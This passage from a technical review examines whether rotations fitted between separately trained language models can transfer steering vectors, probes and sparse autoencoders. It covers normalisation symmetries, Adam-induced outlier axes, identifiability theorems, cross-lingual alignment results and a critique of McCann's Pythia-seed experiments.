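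LayerNorm, the older alternative, first subtracts the mean of the activation's coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so not every rotation preserves the operation. One can absorb the subtraction into the neighbouring weights and use RMSNorm instead. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the resulting symmetry to rectangular matrices with orthonormal columns, which embed a transformer's residual stream in a wider one without changing what the transformer computes. Models of different widths can therefore be identical up to the kind of map that Procrustes fits from a narrow model to a wide one.

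These arguments apply to the residual stream. Inside a layer, ReLU sets negative values to zero in each coordinate separately, so the only changes of basis it permits are reordering the coordinates and multiplying each by a positive number. Murphy and Brostow show that the same holds for a convolutional video network that passes ReLU outputs from block to block. The angles between vectors in such a network depend on the arbitrary scale of each coordinate, so there is less reason to expect a rotation alone to match two of these networks.

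In a transformer, by contrast, normalisation makes the angles between vectors part of the computation. If two steering vectors are 40 degrees apart in the residual stream, no rewriting of the model in other coordinates can make them 60 degrees apart. But the theorem applies only to rewritten copies of the same network. Two independently trained models could each have well-defined angles and still arrange the same concepts differently. Murphy and Brostow make this point, and when they replaced LayerNorm in a small vision transformer with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, rotations did no worse relative to ridge maps than they had with LayerNorm.

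### Preferred axes and outlier dimensions

Elhage and colleagues began their work on privileged bases with the observation that, in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. One might not expect such outliers if the choice of axes makes no difference to the function, because a feature in a random direction would be spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

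In a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, they found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are, over the coordinates of each activation. Random axes should give a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

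The model did not need these axes to compute. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has no preferred axes, and the outliers remained. They rotated all the weights of the trained model, and its loss changed by far less than it varies between random seeds. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and its activations had heavy tails in the coordinates used inside the layers but not in those of the stream.

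This left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on LessWrong, reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolated the effect in a much simpler matrix-fitting task. Rotating the initial weights changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. Gradient descent found the same matrix after rotation to within rounding error, and so did Adam when the initial weights were only reordered or changed in sign.

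Preferred axes thus result from training and are not required by the function, and a rotation can still carry a vector from one model to another. If different models preferred the same axes, however, that rotation could be easier to find. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for shared axes among 12 language models from six families. For each coordinate of one model, they used some sentences to find the most correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on other sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs they compared, but the best rotation did much better.

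This modest agreement is compatible with McCann's finding that the fitted rotations between Pythia seeds look uniformly random. McCann compared the rotations' distances from the identity, and their eigenvalues, with those expected of random rotations. A random reordering of 512 axes has almost the same distance from the identity, to within about 0.1%, and its eigenvalues are spread almost as evenly, so these tests are poor at detecting axes that two models share in a different order. Even so, a difference between 0.27 and 0.25 is too small to make fitting a rotation unnecessary.

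### Matching Gram matrices imply a rotation

Two models trained separately are a rotation apart only if they arrange the same concepts in the same shape, which one can check without fitting anything. Place n centred vectors from the source in the rows of a matrix X, and the corresponding vectors from the target in the rows of Y. The result that Murphy and Brostow use is that Y equals X up to a rotation and one common scale factor c exactly when the Gram matrices satisfy

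YYᵀ = c²XXᵀ.

If Y = cXR and R preserves lengths and angles, then each inner product between rows of Y is c² times the inner product between the corresponding rows of X, so the two Gram matrices are proportional.

For the converse, call the rows x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ, and define a map that sends each combination a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ to a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ. With the numbers aᵢ collected in a column a, the squared length of the result is

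aᵀYYᵀa = c² aᵀXXᵀa,

which is c² times the squared length of the original combination. Two different sets of numbers might give the same source vector, but their difference then gives a source vector of length zero, and so a target vector of length zero too. The map is therefore well defined. It is linear and multiplies every length by c, so it is a rotation times c.

The stretched example from the previous section fails this test. The squared lengths of the three source activations are 4, 1 and 5, and those of the stretched target activations are 36, 1 and 37. The two sets of lengths don't differ by a common factor, so no rotation can match the activations exactly.

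Like the fit, the result covers only steering vectors in the span of the source vectors. The lengths matter as well as the angles. If the target's vectors have the right angles but one is twice as long as it should be, the Gram matrices aren't proportional. A comparison based on cosines would not detect the difference in length, because it sets every vector to length 1.

For J-lens vectors, the entries of the Gram matrix also predict the side effects of steering: to first order, pushing a model along one word's vector changes another word's score in proportion to the inner product of the two vectors. A push toward "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". If two models have the same pattern of side effects, and their vectors have proportional lengths, their J-lens vectors must differ by a rotation. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that a rotation nearly suffices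 because models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes. The equivalence makes that conjecture precise, but it doesn't explain why training should produce matching Gram matrices.

### What training determines

A representation is identifiable if training on unlimited data determines it up to some known kind of transformation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies models that assign an output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In a language model, x is the preceding text, f(x) is the final activation, and g(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y.

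Suppose that a second model, with functions f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens y₁ and y₂ removes the normalising constant and leaves

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

With d suitable pairs of tokens, these equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between unembedding vectors. If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x), with the same matrix A for every text. The theorem requires at least d + 1 possible outputs, and language models meet this requirement because their vocabularies are much larger than their widths.

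The training objective does not restrict A to a rotation. Replacing f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg leaves every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on dot products between final activations and unembedding vectors. Normalisation does restrict A, by an argument worked out here. Under RMSNorm, with the gain absorbed into the unembedding, f(x) has length √d in both models. A must then preserve the length of every final activation, and if the texts are varied enough, only a rotation can do that. Two such models with identical outputs would therefore differ by a rotation at the last layer. But separately trained models never have identical outputs, and researchers usually steer at middle layers, which the theorem does not cover.

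Other results derive the representation from a model of how the data arose. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each input comes from a point on a sphere, whose coordinates are hidden factors such as an object's position and size. It also assumes that different points produce different inputs, and that the points of each class cluster around a centre according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. Under these assumptions, a classifier that globally minimises the cross-entropy loss represents the factors up to a linear map. For a related task in which every training example is its own class, the map is a rotation and a rescaling if the classifier's weight vectors have length 1.

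In simulated data that met the assumptions, a linear map from the classifier's representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the hidden factors when there were 5 of them, but 82.1% when there were 20. A global minimum is evidently hard to reach even in small problems, and residual streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Contrastive learning gives a rotation more directly. It trains a network to give similar representations to related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar representations to unrelated ones. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) again places the hidden factors on a sphere, now spread uniformly, with the factors of related inputs distributed around each other by a von Mises–Fisher distribution. It also assumes that different factors give different inputs, that the network's representations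 lie on a sphere, and that training uses unlimited unrelated examples and reaches the minimum of the loss. Under these assumptions, the inner products between representations are proportional to those between the factors, so the network recovers the factors up to a rotation. Two networks trained this way on the same factors therefore differ by a rotation. When the factors fill a convex region of ordinary space instead of a sphere, the general result recovers them only up to an invertible affine map.

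*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) extends this kind of result to separately trained models of images and text. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting the representation of one input from that of a related input. The theorem assumes a finite set of world states, each with exactly one image and one caption that no other state shares. Training must reach its optimum, and both models must learn from pairs that link the same states with the same frequencies. The representations must also be white, meaning that their variance is equal in every direction.

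Such a model learns the leading eigenvectors of a matrix K that records how strongly the pairs link each state to each other state. If the kth eigenvalue, not counting the trivial one for a constant function, is larger than the next, the k-dimensional representation is unique up to a rotation, and the image and text models agree up to a rotation. If the two models learn from different pairs, with matrices K₁ and K₂, the root-mean-square distance that remains after the best rotation is at most

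(2√2/γ) ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where γ is the gap between the kth eigenvalue and the next in the second model's matrix. A small gap makes the guarantee weak.

The gap is disputed. Balestriero and LeCun describe good training pairs as two observations of one scene. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, replies that such pairs never link different states if each observation determines its state. K is then the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and there is no gap. Any white representation of the states is optimal, and with enough states two optimal models can be completely unrelated. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, the family of optimal representations has 436 free parameters, of which rotation accounts for only 28.

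Li's argument shows that two views of the same scene are not enough in the idealised setting, and that one has to establish the gap separately. It does not refute the theorem, which also covers pairs that link different but related states. Li adds that a real caption describes only part of an image, so the experiments in the original paper don't meet the theorem's assumptions either.

For language models, the theorem offers little support. Balestriero and LeCun classify next-token prediction as learning from poor pairs, because a text and its continuation share features of the document that are unrelated to the world it describes. The theorem also applies to white representations, where training has already removed any stretch, but the raw activations of language models are far from white.

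### How much of the effect survives

None of these theorems describes how the target responds when the transferred vector is only approximately right. The bound below is derived here and does not come from a published source. Let g be the gradient of the behaviour of interest with respect to the target's activation. For a small push v, the behaviour changes by approximately g·v. Let b be the native vector and t the transferred vector, scaled to the same length. Let θ be the angle between t and b, and φ the angle between b and g. The native vector works only if φ is below 90 degrees.

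Both t and g have a part along b and a part at right angles to it. If z is the cosine of the angle between their perpendicular parts, the retention is

(g·t)/(g·b) = cos θ + z tan φ sin θ.

Since z ranges from −1 to 1, retention lies between cos(φ + θ)/cos φ and cos(φ − θ)/cos φ. If the transferred vector has the wrong length, retention is also multiplied by the ratio of the lengths.

| Angle φ between native vector and gradient | Retention at θ = 10° (cosine 0.98) | Retention at θ = 30° (cosine 0.87) |
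|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.81 to 1.16 | 0.37 to 1.37 |
| 60° | 0.68 to 1.29 | 0.00 to 1.73 |
| 80° | 0.00 to 1.97 | −1.97 to 3.70 |

Even a transferred vector with a cosine of 0.87 to the native vector (θ of about 30 degrees) may not reproduce its effect. When φ is 80 degrees, only about 17% of the native vector's length points along the gradient. The error in the transferred vector can outweigh that part and reverse the effect, or add to it and make the effect stronger than the native vector's. The transferred vector's effect is guaranteed to have the same sign as the native vector's only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees.

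These are worst cases. If the error points in a random direction, z is typically about 1/√d in size. At a width of 4,096, with θ at 30 degrees and φ at 80, retention would usually fall within about 0.04 of 0.87. But a native vector may be much closer to perpendicular to the gradient, and if the cosine between them is 0.02, the typical deviation grows to about 0.39. A fitted map's errors also may not be random. A rotation that ignores a stretch makes the same error every time, possibly in directions to which the target is especially sensitive.

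When the target is an exact rotated copy of the source, the transferred vector equals the native one and retention is 1 for a push of any size. Otherwise, a good fit between activations limits θ but gives no information about z, because the activations do not show how later layers use them. Comparing g·t with g·b tests this directly, and computing g takes one backward pass through the target model.

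The comparison is reliable only for small pushes. At larger strengths, normalisation limits the effect, because each further increase in the push changes the activation's direction less. The gradient also varies between prompts. When Murphy and Brostow steered 19 language models with their own J-lens vectors at a strength of 1, the first-order predictions of side effects had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes. The linear calculation is therefore a useful guide to which vectors will transfer, but measuring how much of the effect remains requires steering the target model.

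## Measurements of shared geometry without steering

Researchers can test a rotation between two models without steering either one. They fit the rotation on some inputs and then test it on new ones. In a matching test, the rotated source activation for a sentence should be closer to the target's activation for that sentence than to its activations for other sentences. Alternatively, researchers check whether a probe trained on the target's activations also works on rotated source activations. Matching tests are older than transformers and began with machine translation.

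### Translating words with a rotation

Early language models gave each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained such vectors separately on English and Spanish text and noticed that the words for numbers and animals formed similar arrangements in both. They fitted an unconstrained linear map on the 5,000 most frequent English words and their Spanish translations. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and took the Spanish word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. With vectors trained on several billion words, the top candidate was correct for 53% of test words, and the correct word was among the top five for 75%.

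Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, pointed out a mismatch in this procedure. The fit minimises squared distance, but the translation step compares cosines. They scaled every word vector to length 1 and required the map W to be orthogonal. For a source word x and its translation z, this gives

‖Wx − z‖² = 2 − 2 cos(Wx, z),

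so the map with the smallest squared error is also the map with the highest average cosine. On 6,000 English–Spanish word pairs, accuracy rose from between 21% and 35%, depending on the widths of the vectors, to between 39% and 41%.

That experiment changed the vectors and the map together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality. The results suggest that the constraint also reduced overfitting. When both widths grew from 300 to 700, the unconstrained map's accuracy fell from 30% to 21%, while the orthogonal map's rose slightly. At width 700, the unconstrained map has 490,000 free coefficients, but each fit used only 5,400 word pairs.

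Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, added that an orthogonal map preserves all distances between source words, so it cannot damage the relations the source vectors already capture. To find a map without a dictionary, they trained it against a second network that learned to distinguish mapped source vectors from target vectors, until the two sets looked alike. They then computed a Procrustes rotation from pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours. On English–Italian, this reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary. Correcting for hubs, which are vectors that are the nearest neighbour of many unrelated words, raised accuracy both with and without a dictionary.

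The approach assumes that the two languages' word vectors have approximately the same shape, as *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) notes. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate linear maps to different neighbourhoods of words and found that the maps differed, more so for neighbourhoods further apart. A single map for the whole vocabulary therefore fits some words better than others. The same could be true of a rotation used to transfer steering vectors between models.

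### Nine models trained on nine languages

Word vectors come from very simple models. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on transformers in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used models from the Goldfish family, each trained on text in one of nine languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The models share an architecture with 12 layers and a width of 768, but have separate vocabularies, weights and training texts. An audit found that at most 0.1% of the lines in the non-English training texts were in English, so leaked English is unlikely to explain a match.

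Before fitting any map, Zhou and colleagues measured CKA on sentences and their translations. At the last layer, it averaged 0.78 on one standard set of parallel sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences in one language. CKA was lower for individual words, at 0.38 and 0.03 when shuffled. It was higher for languages with similar syntax and for models trained on more text. It also stayed high among five larger models that different research groups had trained on five different languages, at 0.71 compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

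They used about 5,000 parallel sentences for each pair of languages, 80% to fit the rotations and the rest for testing. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, giving later tokens more weight. Nine languages make 36 pairs, and fitting in both directions gives 72 maps of each kind. For each test sentence, they mapped the source activation and ranked the target model's sentences by cosine similarity to the result, counting a success if the translation came first. In the harder version of the test, the candidates also included the fitting sentences.

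| Map at the last layer | Retrieval among test sentences | Retrieval among all sentences | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

The affine map is a ridge map with an added offset, and the neural network has one hidden layer. Without a map, retrieval is close to chance even though all the models have the same width, so these models don't share coordinates. After a single rotation, retrieval matches most sentences to their translations.

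Retrieval was most accurate with rotations fitted between layers 6 and 8, rather than at the last layer. These rotations picked the right translation out of all sentences for 98.1% of English sentences when the target was French, 98.7% when it was Russian and 92.2% when it was Arabic. This is encouraging for steering, which usually works best at middle layers.

### Lower error but worse retrieval

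The affine map had 36% lower squared error than the rotation but retrieved fewer sentences. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the errors were also measured on test sentences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that squared error and retrieval measure different things. An unconstrained map can lower its error by shrinking whatever it predicts unreliably, but this changes the angles between sentences, which retrieval depends on.

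Suppose the target's activations for two sentences are (5, 5) and (5, 1), and the rotated source activation for the first sentence is (5, 9). The squared error is 16, but retrieval succeeds because the rotated activation is 16 degrees from the correct sentence and 50 degrees from the other. Now suppose the second coordinate predicts the target poorly across the whole dataset, so a least-squares map shrinks it to a quarter of its size. The mapped activation becomes (5, 2.25), and the squared error falls to about 7.6. But retrieval now fails because the map shrank the only coordinate that distinguishes the two sentences, leaving the activation 21 degrees from the correct sentence and 13 degrees from the wrong one.

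Retrieval accuracy can also be high despite large errors, because the correct candidate only has to match better than the others. At layer 8, for rotations from English to French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the remaining error was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. If the source and target activations are equally large overall, this implies an average cosine of only about 0.57 to 0.69 between a rotated activation and its match. A steering vector might transfer more accurately than a single sentence, because a mean difference averages over many texts and partly cancels their individual errors. An error common to all of the texts, such as a stretch that a rotation cannot reproduce, would not cancel.

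For the same four languages, 68% to 73% of this squared error fell outside the target's 50 main directions, in directions along which its activations vary little. Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors there may matter little to the model. That is plausible for retrieval but less safe to assume for steering, because later layers can respond strongly to such directions, and a steering vector may have much of its length in them.

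### Rotating one language onto another inside a model

RoSh (rotation and shift), the fact-checking method of Ahmad and colleagues, maps a model's activations on non-English claims onto its activations on the same claims in English, at up to three layers. Unlike a retrieval test, RoSh changes activations while the model runs. However, its purpose is to make existing information readable, in this case by the model's later layers rather than by a probe.

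The study used 1,500 claims in eight languages, half for fitting and half for testing. Before correction, the eight models had an average AUROC of 0.870 on English claims and 0.823 on the others. RoSh closed 75% of this gap on average. The largest improvement was for Arabic claims in Llama-3B, where the AUROC rose from 0.523, which is close to chance, to 0.841. Of the 56 combinations of model and language, 51 improved, and the largest drop in AUROC was 0.005.

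The random and shuffled rotations described earlier made the verdicts much worse than no correction. Other controls tested whether the rotation's layer and direction mattered. Applying the correct rotation at the wrong layer gave 0.793, below the 0.820 of the untouched models in the same comparison. Applying the inverse rotation to English claims lowered their AUROC from 0.870 to 0.842.

A ridge map fitted on the same claims also did worse than no correction, scoring 0.786 against 0.853 for RoSh. With 750 claims and at least 3,072 dimensions, the ridge map deletes any part of an activation outside the span of the fitting claims. But almost all of a new claim's activation lies within that span, as noted earlier, so most of the harm probably came from the map stretching and shrinking activations there. The strength of the ridge penalty was fixed in advance, and a tuned penalty might have done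 better. Zhou and colleagues tuned theirs, though, and the rotation still retrieved more sentences than the ridge map.

RoSh is weaker evidence about transfer between models than it looks from these numbers. Both languages pass through the same weights, so their activations already share a coordinate system. The result shows that a rotation can restore information to a form a model can use, but two separately trained models may differ in ways that two languages in one model do not.

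### Reading one model's beliefs with another model's probe

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compared the separately trained models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They studied what a model infers about the person it is talking to. After each conversation, the model answered multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, income and whether the user's intent was benign. They counted these answers as the model's beliefs, whether or not they were true.

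For each model, Holmov and colleagues trained a linear map that compresses an activation into a "user vector" of 128 numbers. A second map writes this vector into a copy of the model that was not given the conversation. They trained the two maps together so that the copy would give the same answers as the original, then trained probes to read each belief from the user vector.

CKA between the user vectors of different models ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.01 after permutation. The study averaged the user vectors for each possible answer, such as those from all conversations in which the model inferred a low income. It matched these averages, or class centroids, between two models to fit one rotation and one scale factor.

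Holmov and colleagues tested three pairs of models, using between 25,000 and 27,000 conversations per pair in which the two models held different beliefs about the user. They mapped the source model's user vector into the target's space and applied the target's probe to it. The probe returned the source's belief in 53% or 54% of cases for every pair, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Because the two models' beliefs always differed, these successes cannot come from the models happening to hold the same belief.

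The design makes success easier in some respects. The fit matches the average for "low income" in one model to the average for "low income" in the other, and the probe then has to separate those same classes, which is close to the circular design described earlier. A random rotation is also an easy control to beat, and a rotation fitted on averages with mismatched labels would be a harder test. Many of the test conversations must also have come from the training data, since the held-out set contained only about 7,000.

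The 54% rate may also understate how well the models' user vectors correspond, because the data determine only part of the rotation. The 13 attributes have 44 possible answers in total, so after centring, the centroids span at most 43 of the 128 dimensions. The rest of the rotation is arbitrary and could add noise to the probe's input.

Holmov and colleagues describe the target model as adopting the source's belief, but they gave the mapped vector only to the target's probe. They had a map for writing user vectors into each model and had used it to change that model's answers. They could have tested steering directly by writing a transferred vector into the target.

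### Why a readable direction may not steer

When a rotation aligns two models' activations on new sentences, or lets a probe work on them, the models agree on which concepts are similar and along which directions concepts differ. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) measures this agreement without fitting a rotation. It describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a set of anchor inputs that both models have processed, because a rotation leaves these angles unchanged.

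All of these measurements depend only on the activations at the chosen layer, not on the weights after it. Suppose two models have identical activations at layer 10, and the second coordinate tracks whether a statement is true. Only one model's later layers use that coordinate. Retrieval between the models would be perfect, and a probe for truth would transfer perfectly, but pushing activations along the coordinate would change the answers of only the model that uses it.

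A linear probe on Llama-3B's activations separated true Arabic claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.871, while the model's own uncorrected verdicts were close to guesses. The later layers made almost no use of the information present in those activations.

Zhou and colleagues also inserted rotated activations into the target model. They gave the English model a prompt about one country's capital and the German model a prompt about another's. At the country's name in the German prompt, they replaced the German model's activations with rotated English ones, from a chosen layer through the last. In 85% of 870 combinations, this raised the probability of the capital that matched the English prompt. Inserting the German model's own activations for the English prompt's country did so in 98%, and inserting random activations with the same mean and covariance as the English model's did in about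 half.

Across five target languages, the rotated activations succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% for the target language's own activations. The result is not circular, because the rotations were fitted on whole sentences, not on country names or capitals. The affine map did worse here too, often raising the original capital's probability more than the new one's.

These rates are somewhat generous. Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer for each language based on its results, and with a fixed starting layer the English–German rate was 80%. They counted any rise in probability as a success, even if the model's top answer stayed the same. Replacing a word's whole activation at most of the layers is also a much larger intervention than adding one vector at one layer, so a steering vector could fail to transfer between models that pass this test.

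## Experiments on models that differ in random seed or training stage

Two models that differ only in their random seed are the easiest case for transfer. They share an architecture, width and tokenizer, which avoids problems with pairing activations and mapping between widths. A rotation that can't transfer vectors between such models is unlikely to do so between model families. McCann's study of the Pythia seeds covers this case in the most detail, but most of it concerns SAEs, and its steering experiments don't use the rotation.

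### Moving a sparse autoencoder between seeds

McCann used models of two sizes. The smaller models are two-layer transformers with 104,448 parameters and a width of 64, trained on sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position, the model outputs the current symbol, the number of open brackets, and whether the sequence has been valid so far. Five of these models share frozen input and output weights copied from the first, and McCann trained five more independently. The larger models are the nine Pythia-70m seeds, which have about 700 times as many parameters and were trained on ordinary text.

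McCann trained an SAE on one seed's activations and applied it to another seed's activations on the same inputs. The score is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

On Pythia, the average score across seeds ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer, and was negative at every site from layer 2 onward. After a single Procrustes rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99, and did best in the middle layers. Among the independently trained bracket models, the score was between −1.53 and −0.58 before rotation and between 0.965 and 0.987 after it.

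This is a large recovery, but an SAE can evidently explain most of the variance in any vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. McCann also gave the bracket-model SAE random Gaussian vectors of this kind, and it reconstructed them with a score of 0.94 to 0.98. The recovery therefore shows that the rotation lined up the directions of high variance, but not that it matched the activations for each individual text. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would help to separate these two possibilities, but McCann reports no such control. Another useful control would correct only the difference between the two models' average activations, to show how much of the recovery needs a rotation.

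A stricter test is whether each SAE feature fires on the same tokens in both models. McCann ran the first seed's SAE on both sets of activations and correlated each feature's strength across tokens. On Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01–0.08 before rotation and 0.25–0.44 after it. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to 15–51%, depending on the layer. On the bracket models with shared weights, the average correlation was 0.03–0.51 before rotation and 0.27–0.74 after it.

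A correlation of 0.44 means that a feature's firing in one model accounts for only about a fifth of the variance of its firing in the other, although McCann describes what the rotation misses as a small residual. A feature can depend on a small part of the activation, so an error that barely affects explained variance may be enough to switch it on or off. A steering vector taken from a single SAE feature could be similarly fragile.

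### Steering without the rotation

For steering, McCann computed mean differences in one model and added them to the others unchanged. On the bracket models with shared input and output weights, three vectors behaved in three ways:

- A vector that shifts the count of open brackets worked as well in the other models as in its own. At a strength of 2, its effect was 1.02 times as large. McCann attributes this to the shared output weights, which read the count from the same direction in every model.
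- A vector that suppresses the "invalid" output needed about four times the strength to have the same effect.
- A vector that amplifies the signal for closing brackets had no effect in its own model at a strength of 0.5, but it lowered accuracy in the others by 0.183. At a strength of 1, its effect in the other models was 8.43 times as large as in its own.

McCann calls the last pattern "inverted" transfer. All the vectors from the Pythia seeds, which share no weights, showed it. The vectors were for sentiment, a bias toward one of two names, and the size of numbers. Each was computed at layer 3 from 20 sentences per class. At every strength tested, the effect in other seeds was between 1.8 and 10.0 times as large as in the original seed.

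The measurements do not show that a vector for positive sentiment made the other models more negative, although the word "inverted" suggests this and McCann describes the sign as reversed. On Pythia, McCann measured the effect as a KL divergence, which grows with any change in the model's predictions and is never negative. A ratio above 1 therefore means that the vector disturbed the other models more than its own. The bracket result is also a disturbance, because the vector had no effect in its own model and so there was no sign to reverse.

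Random rotations would not produce a reversal either. At a width of 512, the cosine between a vector and a randomly rotated copy of it is typically about 0.04 in absolute value, so the unrotated sentiment vector should barely affect sentiment in a model trained from another seed. The size of the disturbance also has a plausible explanation, though McCann did not test it. A mean difference tends to lie in a direction along which its own model's activations vary a great deal, so adding it keeps them within their usual range. In another seed's model, the same vector may point in a direction along which activations hardly vary, and adding it then takes them far outside their usual range.

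Neither McCann's paper nor its appendices report a steering test with a rotated vector, although the abstract presents the transfer of steering vectors as a result and McCann recommends fitting a rotation and applying it to the vector before use. McCann lists the prediction that rotated vectors will transfer as qualitatively confirmed on Pythia, but cites only the failure of unrotated ones. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's post about the study, lists the improvement from rotation among the predictions that could still prove wrong. A proper test would compare the rotated vector with the target model's native one, using a measure that shows the direction of the effect, such as the probability of positive words.

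McCann aligned the weights of four bracket models with those of the first as closely as the architecture's symmetries allowed, then used the effect of removing each of ten components from the first model to predict the effect in the others. The predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, although three of the four models produced nearly the same outputs as the first. Models with matching activations can evidently distribute computation differently among their components. This need not weaken a steering vector, whose effect depends on all the later layers together, but it is a reason to measure that effect instead of inferring it from the activations.

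### Are the rotations uniformly random?

McCann's boldest claim is that the rotation between two Pythia seeds is a uniform random draw from all possible rotations. In the post, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim above all. The objections below are original to this report.

The first piece of evidence is the distance between the fitted rotation R and the identity matrix I, which averaged 31.99. For any rotation of d dimensions,

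‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R,

so the distance depends only on the trace. Dividing the trace by d gives the average cosine between each coordinate axis and its rotated image. When the trace is zero, the distance is √(2d), which is 32 at a width of 512, and even a trace of 10 gives 31.7. A distance of 31.99 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.0006. This is good evidence that the seeds do not share a coordinate system, but almost any rotation without a tendency to leave directions in place would give the same distance.

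The eigenvalues of R also match those of random rotations (p ≈ 1.000), but a non-random reordering of the axes can pass both tests, just as the random reordering discussed earlier does. For example, the cyclic permutation, which moves every coordinate along one place and the last to the front, is at a distance of exactly 32 from the identity, and its 512 eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle. The high p-value is not strong support either, because the test assumes independent values, while the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and so are spread more evenly than independent values would be.

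A third test does rule out such reorderings. McCann searched for the reordering of coordinates closest to R and found that it was 29.6 away, about the distance expected for a random matrix. But a cyclic permutation of some other set of perpendicular axes, such as the directions in which the activations vary most, would have the same trace and eigenvalues as a cyclic permutation of the coordinates, and would usually be far from every reordering of them.

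All of these tests examine one rotation at a time, but uniformity is a property of the whole set of rotations. If the same rotation related the first seed to each of the other eight, every copy could pass. A better test would map the main directions of the first model into the other models and check whether they land in unrelated places. It should also give more weight to directions in which activations vary more, because the trace and eigenvalues weight all 512 directions equally, including those where the fit is largely arbitrary.

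We still have good reason to expect something close to uniformity, because Gaussian starting weights favour no direction. Adam does favour some axes, but de Varda and colleagues found that these axes agree only slightly between models. The distinction hardly matters for steering, since one must fit the rotation in either case.

### Why the dictionaries match before rotation

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, at least 99% of the SAE features at intermediate layers of one Pythia seed matched a feature in another seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The best matches had an average cosine similarity between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann suggests that the decoders of the two SAEs agree, while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

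A decoder's directions lie in the same space as the activations it reconstructs. If the second model's features were randomly rotated copies of the first's, the best match for a feature among 4,096 candidates would have a cosine of about 0.16 (calculated for this report), and still below 0.2 with four times as many candidates. A cosine of 0.92 therefore rules out random rotations, unless the decoder directions largely reflect something other than the models' features.

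One possible explanation is the starting weights of the SAEs. A decoder usually starts as a set of random directions. If McCann started every SAE from the same random numbers and training moved the directions only a little, the decoders would match each other regardless of what the models had learned. McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised, so this is a conjecture, but other work makes it plausible.

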